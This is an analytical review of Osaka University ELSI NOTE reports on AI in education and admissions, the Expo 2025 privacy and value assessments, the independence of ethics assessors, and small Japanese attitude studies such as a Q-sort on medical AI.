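Generative AI has changed the problems that AI raises in education. Kishimoto (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education*, observes that older systems analysed pupils, whereas pupils use generative AI themselves, which increases both the possible benefits and the risks to them. In one Tokyo school, more than half of about 250 first-year pupils gave the same wrong answer in their science homework because they had copied it from the AI summary on a search page.

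Li and colleagues chose the cases in No. 62 much more systematically. They searched four English-language news sites on higher education, a Japanese university press service and four Japanese newspapers for the five years to November 2024, and added a manual Google search. They kept reports of universities actually using AI in admissions. In these reports, universities both in Japan and abroad used chatbots for applicants and automated essay assessment. Only Japanese universities used AI to monitor online exams and check whether applicants were ready for university, and only foreign ones used it to sort application documents.

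The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system called GRADE in 2013 to predict which doctoral applicants the selectors would accept. It dropped GRADE in 2020 because the system could reproduce old biases against minorities. Li and colleagues call for universities to check such systems for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. They acknowledge that their findings are incomplete because universities often keep admissions practices private. News reports and press releases probably also cover launches more than failures.

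No. 63 (2025), by Tsujimura, Yamaguchi and colleagues, is a practical guide to using personal data in the age of AI. It came out of a programme that Japan's education ministry funds to build research hubs for a data-driven society. Three of the guide's four authors, including Kishimoto, work at or with the university's D3 Center, which houses one of these hubs.

### Consent at Expo 2025

Few people read a privacy policy before agreeing to it, so the organisers of Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka, tried to give visitors something more useful. Kishimoto (2025) describes their approach, a value and privacy impact assessment (VPIA), in *"VPIA" An Initiative for Responsible Data Utilization*, No. 65. Each provider had to set out the benefits of its service as well as the risks, whereas an ordinary privacy impact assessment takes the benefits for granted.

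The assessment covered all ten services that shared visitors' personal data through their Expo accounts. Eight had a full assessment and two a partial one. Five outside reviewers, chosen to represent groups such as users, young people and foreigners, then read each full report and answered six questions on whether they could understand it. They did not judge whether the service was acceptable. Visitors could open the results through a small icon of a pair of scales on the consent screen.

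Visitors gave consent about 2.8 million times, and Kishimoto reports no notable incidents. More than 1,000 comments arrived in the first month. Many praised the explanations, while others complained that the explanations were too long. Kishimoto doesn't report how many people opened an assessment before agreeing, so it is unclear how much better informed their consent was than usual.

Nippon.com's *Too Much Information* (2025) criticized the Expo website for demanding too much personal data and argued that an event for international visitors should have met other countries' standards. Kishimoto does not discuss this criticism. The complaint concerned the system that managed Expo accounts, which was one of the two with only a partial assessment. That assessment skipped the steps on data handling and risk and did not go to the outside reviewers.

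### Assessors and assessed

An organisation can commission an ethics assessment, announce that it has taken the issues seriously, carry on as planned, and point to the experts if something goes wrong. Critics call this "ethics washing". The Center is open to this charge because it often works for or with the organisations it assesses.

For No. 43, the university employs most of the assessors, and NEC, which supplied the system, helped to design the method. Takanori Tanaka, the second author, was on secondment from NEC. A 2023 conference paper by Tanaka, Mizumachi and colleagues, from the same joint project, has eleven authors, including two more NEC employees. No students or other users took part in the scoring. Kishimoto and colleagues describe their position as like that of a third party, which overstates their independence.

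The Expo had a similar overlap. Kishimoto sat on the committee that designed the assessments he describes, and Amelia Katirai, a co-author of No. 43, was one of the five reviewers. In No. 64, another note on the Expo, Kishimoto calls himself a fan of the event and says he went 42 times.

Mercari reviews its own research. In June 2021 it published ethics guidelines for research and development, based on its work with the Center. Kishimoto's slides from July 2024 list No. 40, which covers the application form for this review, among the results of the partnership. Researchers use the form to describe a planned study, and the reviewers start from that description. Because the form is for research, an ordinary business decision would presumably not be reviewed this way, much as the university's ethics committees did not review the entrance cameras.

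Kishimoto defends working closely with companies. "We are not consultants," he told Recruit's higher-education research institute (2023), explaining that the Center does not just deliver a report and leave, and that company staff learn by doing the research with it. He also recalled the public outcry over a plan to track people's movements with more than 90 cameras in Osaka's station building, which a review later found legal but very badly explained. An insider can raise such problems before a launch, when an outside critic may not know about the plan.

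Publication is the better defence. According to the slides, the Center's joint research must be as open as possible about its results and process. No. 43 names Tanaka's employer on the first page, lists all 13 risks and shows where each one ended up on the grid. Kishimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains and that they may have missed other risks. An organisation that only wanted cover would be unlikely to publish a list of twelve actions and let people ask whether it had taken them.

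However, "as far as possible" leaves room for exceptions. The assessors also considered the risks to NEC and to the university, but left them out of the note. The note was published in the month of the launch, so students had no time to object. The largest group of risks was worries attributed to poor explanation, so much of the remedy was to explain more, which costs the university less than changing the system. No. 43 still looks like a serious internal review, but it can't replace an independent one.

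Kishimoto and colleagues call a later assessment essential because their second set of scores is a forecast. Only data from the trial could show how often the cameras reject someone they should admit, or whether employees feel pressed to register. Kishimoto's 2025 slides mention the fortnightly meetings but no such results. At the Expo, the forecast missed a problem that a later review found. When the organisers looked again at the eight fully assessed services in August 2025, they learned that staff had struggled to operate the face-recognition payments, a problem nobody had considered beforehand. This was a shortened review by the organisers' own office, because the Expo lasted only six months. The university's entrances have no closing date, so there is time for a full assessment.

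## Studies of what people in Japan think

The team that assessed the university's entrances listed the worries it thought other people would have instead of asking them. Several notes report studies that did ask people, but the samples are small, and only No. 67, from February 2026, is about AI. It presents a Q-sort (an exercise in which people rank statements) on AI in healthcare and describes a first trial of it.

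### Thirty-nine statements about AI in healthcare

Yamamoto and colleagues distinguish opinions, which are judgements on particular matters that new information can change fairly quickly, from values, which are priorities that underlie many judgements. Earlier Japanese research had dealt mostly with opinions. Yusuke Inoue's *Study of Ethical, Legal and Social Issues in Medical AI*, a report to the health ministry for fiscal 2020, found no great hostility to AI itself among patients and the public, but some concern about how it might change doctors and the way they talk to patients. Yamamoto and colleagues want to identify the values behind such answers. They think a hospital that knows the priorities of its patients and staff can predict where the two groups will disagree over a new system.

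The statements came from AIDE, an Osaka University project on AI in healthcare that ran from 2020 to 2023. The project had held a round table with AI researchers and a workshop with a panel of about ten patients and members of the public, analysed Twitter posts, reviewed the literature and run focus groups. Yamamoto and colleagues took about 200 candidate statements from this material and cut them to 39. They kept statements that were short, clear and different from each other. The statements also had to sound about equally respectable, so that nobody could pick the "right" answer. Yamamoto and colleagues then made small changes to the list after the panel commented on it.

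Each statement goes on a card. Participants first sort the cards into three piles of any size, for high, medium and low importance. They then place every card on a grid with nine columns, from +4 for the most important to −4 for the least. Each column holds a fixed number of cards, with few at the ends and many in the middle, so the grid looks like an upside-down pyramid. The order of cards within a column doesn't matter.

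The grid forces people to choose. In an ordinary questionnaire, someone can call safety, fairness and cost all "very important", but here only a few cards fit under +4. However, the ranks are only relative. Someone who thinks all 39 statements matter must still put some of them at −4, so a low rank does not mean that the person rejects the statement.

### From rankings to viewpoints

A small example shows how the analysis works. Three people each rank five statements from +2 to −2:

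| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Multiplying A's and B's ranks for each statement and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8. The correlation is this total divided by 10, the total for two identical rankings (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4). That makes it 0.8, so A and B think much alike. For A and C the total is −10 and the correlation is −1, which means that C's ranking is the reverse of A's.

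Here it is easy to see that A and B share a viewpoint and C holds the opposite one. But 26 people make 325 pairs, so researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few typical rankings behind all the correlations. Each person gets a "loading" on each typical ranking, which measures how closely their own ranking follows it. The researchers then look at which statements stand out in each typical ranking and describe the viewpoint in words, which is a matter of interpretation.

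None of this shows how common a viewpoint is. If the researchers invited 50 more people who agreed with C, C's viewpoint would dominate the sample without becoming any more common in the population.

### The trial run

In December 2023, Yamamoto and colleagues asked 30 members of the public, recruited through a research company, and 37 current or retired medical staff from the university to sort the cards online. The medical staff all had some connection with the research project. Complete data came from 23 members of the public and only three medical staff. Three viewpoints emerged:

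- **Cautious.** People must be ready before AI enters healthcare. Users need training, the system needs maintenance, humans must be able to control it, and social institutions must be able to absorb it.
- **Hopeful but balanced.** AI can make more accurate diagnoses than people, prevent human error and ease staff shortages, but it can't solve everything and should work alongside conventional medicine.
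- **Realist and individualist.** People's circumstances differ, so those who want AI should use it. Hospitals should start where they can and not wait for an ideal system that everyone trusts.

The three viewpoints are better understood as tendencies than as types of people, because many participants do not clearly fit one of them. By a common rule of thumb for Q-sorts, a loading based on 39 statements is meaningful only if it is above about 0.41 or below about -0.41. In the published results, 14 of the 26 people meet that threshold on exactly one viewpoint, though one of the 14 has a negative loading, which means roughly the opposite view. Four people meet it on two viewpoints, and eight on none.

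All three medical staff came closest to the third viewpoint, one of them only weakly. This is very weak evidence about medical staff in general, because three people assigned at random to three viewpoints would all share one about one time in nine. Yamamoto and colleagues did not examine whether age or occupation is related to viewpoint, and they expect that other groups of people might hold different viewpoints.

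At the time of publication, the researchers had not run a larger study, and their data were more than two years old. The delay matters little if values are as stable as their definition implies, but the researchers have not tested that stability by repeating the sort with the same people.

Hospitals may be the next places to use the cards. A Q-sort needs only about ten participants, so Yamamoto and colleagues made a printable set called "Everyone's AI Medical Discussion Cards", with explanations and examples on the back. Anyone can download it free from the project's website, translate it, or add and remove cards. The set is meant to show a group where its members could agree and where they probably won't, without pushing them towards one conclusion. This seems the best use of the method, because a hospital department discussing a new system mainly needs to know what its own people think,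 and a small sample isn't much of a problem for that.

### Students on quantum computers

The other attitude studies are about other technologies. No. 8, by Kuzuya, Iwai and colleagues, is about technology in general. The English list on Osaka University's *ELSI NOTE* page describes it as a literature survey for an international comparison of "ethical awareness" about technology, so it is groundwork for a study of attitudes and has no sample of its own.

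For No. 18, *A Focus group interview survey of university students*, Higo, Nagato and Shikano (2022) interviewed nine Osaka undergraduates online in February 2022. The students met in three groups of three, two from arts subjects and one from the sciences, for about two hours each. They did not know beforehand that the subject was quantum technology. When Higo opened by asking what "cutting-edge science" brought to mind, every group mentioned AI but none mentioned quantum technology.

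All nine had heard of quantum mechanics, but none felt able to explain it. One associated it with fake science because of arguments on Twitter, and another had come across it in a self-help book about attracting good fortune. When asked to invent plausible terms beginning with "quantum", they suggested "quantum television" and "quantum cannon", among others.

The students then watched a 15-minute newspaper video on quantum computers and discussed their hopes and worries. They liked the idea of longer-lasting batteries, fewer traffic jams and better evacuation routes in disasters. They worried about misuse and about a gap between countries with and without the machines. Both arts groups also feared that people who relied on a computer's answers would lose the ability to judge for themselves. The science group raised no specific worries until Higo asked.

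Higo and colleagues compared these discussions with a 2017 British public dialogue, whose 77 participants roughly matched the make-up of the population. The British participants shared the worries about misuse and inequality but said little about the decline of human judgement. This could be a real difference between the countries, or it could come from the video the students had just watched, which showed a computer choosing evacuation routes. Higo and colleagues stress that the two exercises are not strictly comparable and call their own study preliminary. They recruited participants through personal contacts and chose only students so that the conversation would flow.

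The same worry has come up about AI. In Kameyama and Inoue's *Focus Group Interviews on Introducing Medical AI*, a health ministry report for fiscal 2021, members of the public discussed hypothetical cases, such as AI that judges how ill COVID-19 patients are when beds are short. They expected AI to improve some things, but they trusted human involvement and feared that people would lose skill and experience. They also disliked decisions with no human will behind them. Two small studies can't show how widespread this fear is in Japan, but they suggest a good question for a larger survey.

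### Schoolchildren on insect feed

No. 50, *Perceptions and Values on Insect-Based Feed as an Alternative Protein* (Shikano, Ide and Kishimoto, 2024), twice surveyed 52 sixth-graders in Osaki, a town in Kagoshima Prefecture known for recycling, about feeding black soldier fly larvae to cattle and eels. Between the two surveys, in July 2024, the children had a workshop and a lesson from PwC Consulting, the Center's partner in the project. Those who wanted to could look at live larvae.

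| Answer | Before (52 children) | After (51 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the larvae as feed is good or fairly good | 20 | 27 |
| Prefers meat or milk from cattle on ordinary feed | 35 | 21 |
| Wants to eat animals fed on the larvae | 3 | 9 |
| Would never eat them | 5 | 5 |
| A larva farm near home would be bad | 7 | 13 |

The children became more willing to accept the feed, but a few still refused it outright, and more children than before objected to a farm nearby. Shikano and colleagues suggest that seeing the larvae made the idea of a farm more real.

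The study shows how much people's answers depend on what they have just heard. The lesson stressed the environmental benefits, and even the first questionnaire introduced the larvae as good for the environment. Shikano and colleagues accept that the teaching influenced the results to some extent, and that first reactions may fade. The study had no comparison class without the lesson, and children in a town where people are so proud of their recycling may be unusually receptive.

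Shikano and colleagues used AI only as a tool. They had ChatGPT and Claude each sort 234 comments from the workshop into ten categories, then checked the results. The two lists overlapped on disgust, safety, ethics and the environment, but only ChatGPT made a category for fear of the unknown. One example in that category was a child's worry about something like the events of a zombie film.

### Teenagers on social media

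Nos. 53 and 61 are about how young people deal with each other online. AI appears mainly in the introductions, which mention recommendation systems as one cause of social division. For No. 53, *Social Media and Communication*, Wakabayashi and Osawa (2025) interviewed five boys from a state high school in the Tokyo region for about an hour each in October 2024.

The boys knew that messages lose tone and context. One remembered fearing a quarrel in primary school because a message lacked a question mark, and he cleared up the misunderstanding in person the next day. Another stopped using a location-sharing app after a friend turned up unannounced. Most were wary of strangers and posted little or nothing in public. Some also saw advantages in text. One boy preferred messages with people he didn't know well because there are no awkward silences and a sticker can end the conversation.

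For No. 61, Wakabayashi and Osawa tried to observe choices as well as ask about them. In June 2025, four pupils at a private boys' school in Tokyo and two university students who helped with their class imagined that every social media app was about to close. They had to move all their contacts to a single invented app. They placed each kind of person nearer to or further from themselves and decided who could call or message them. Most reserved calls for people they knew well, since a call takes time and is harder to ignore. One pupil would accept messages from unknown fans of his baseball team, but no calls. Another said he called friends who lived far away and sent quick messages to those nearby.

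A teacher watching pointed out that the answers would depend on which real app people had in mind. Some had thought of the messaging app LINE, one of Instagram, and others of both, so Wakabayashi and Osawa could not compare the choices directly. A teacher sat in on each interview for No. 53, and all five boys belonged to the same school club, which may have made them more careful about what they admitted. Wakabayashi and Osawa present No. 53 as a pilot and No. 61 as a record of a workshop, with the analysis to follow elsewhere.

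### What a national survey adds

The series appears to contain no representative national survey of attitudes to AI. Of the five notes with AI in their titles, only No. 67 reports a study in which the authors questioned people. The other four are two case collections, a practical guide and No. 60, which is about press coverage. Judging by their titles on Osaka University's list, No. 46 includes a questionnaire on ethics in the fashion business and No. 47 is based on interviews about educational technology.

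According to the 2025 white paper on information and communications from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI by fiscal 2024, up from 9.1% a year earlier. The figure was 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Within Japan, it ranged from 44.7% among people in their twenties to 15.5% among those in their sixties. The most common reasons for not using generative AI were having no need for it and not knowing how.

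A study of 26 people cannot provide a national percentage, a trend or a comparison between age groups. The ministry's survey was conducted online, so it probably overstates use among older people. It also measures use much better than values, since someone who has never used a chatbot may still have firm views on whether a hospital should use AI.

Yamamoto and colleagues hope that Q-sorts with many different groups might eventually show how the viewpoints are distributed across society. More sorts would probably uncover more viewpoints, but they would not show how common each one is unless the participants were a representative sample of the population. It would be simpler to include short descriptions of the three viewpoints in a national survey and ask people which is closest to their own.
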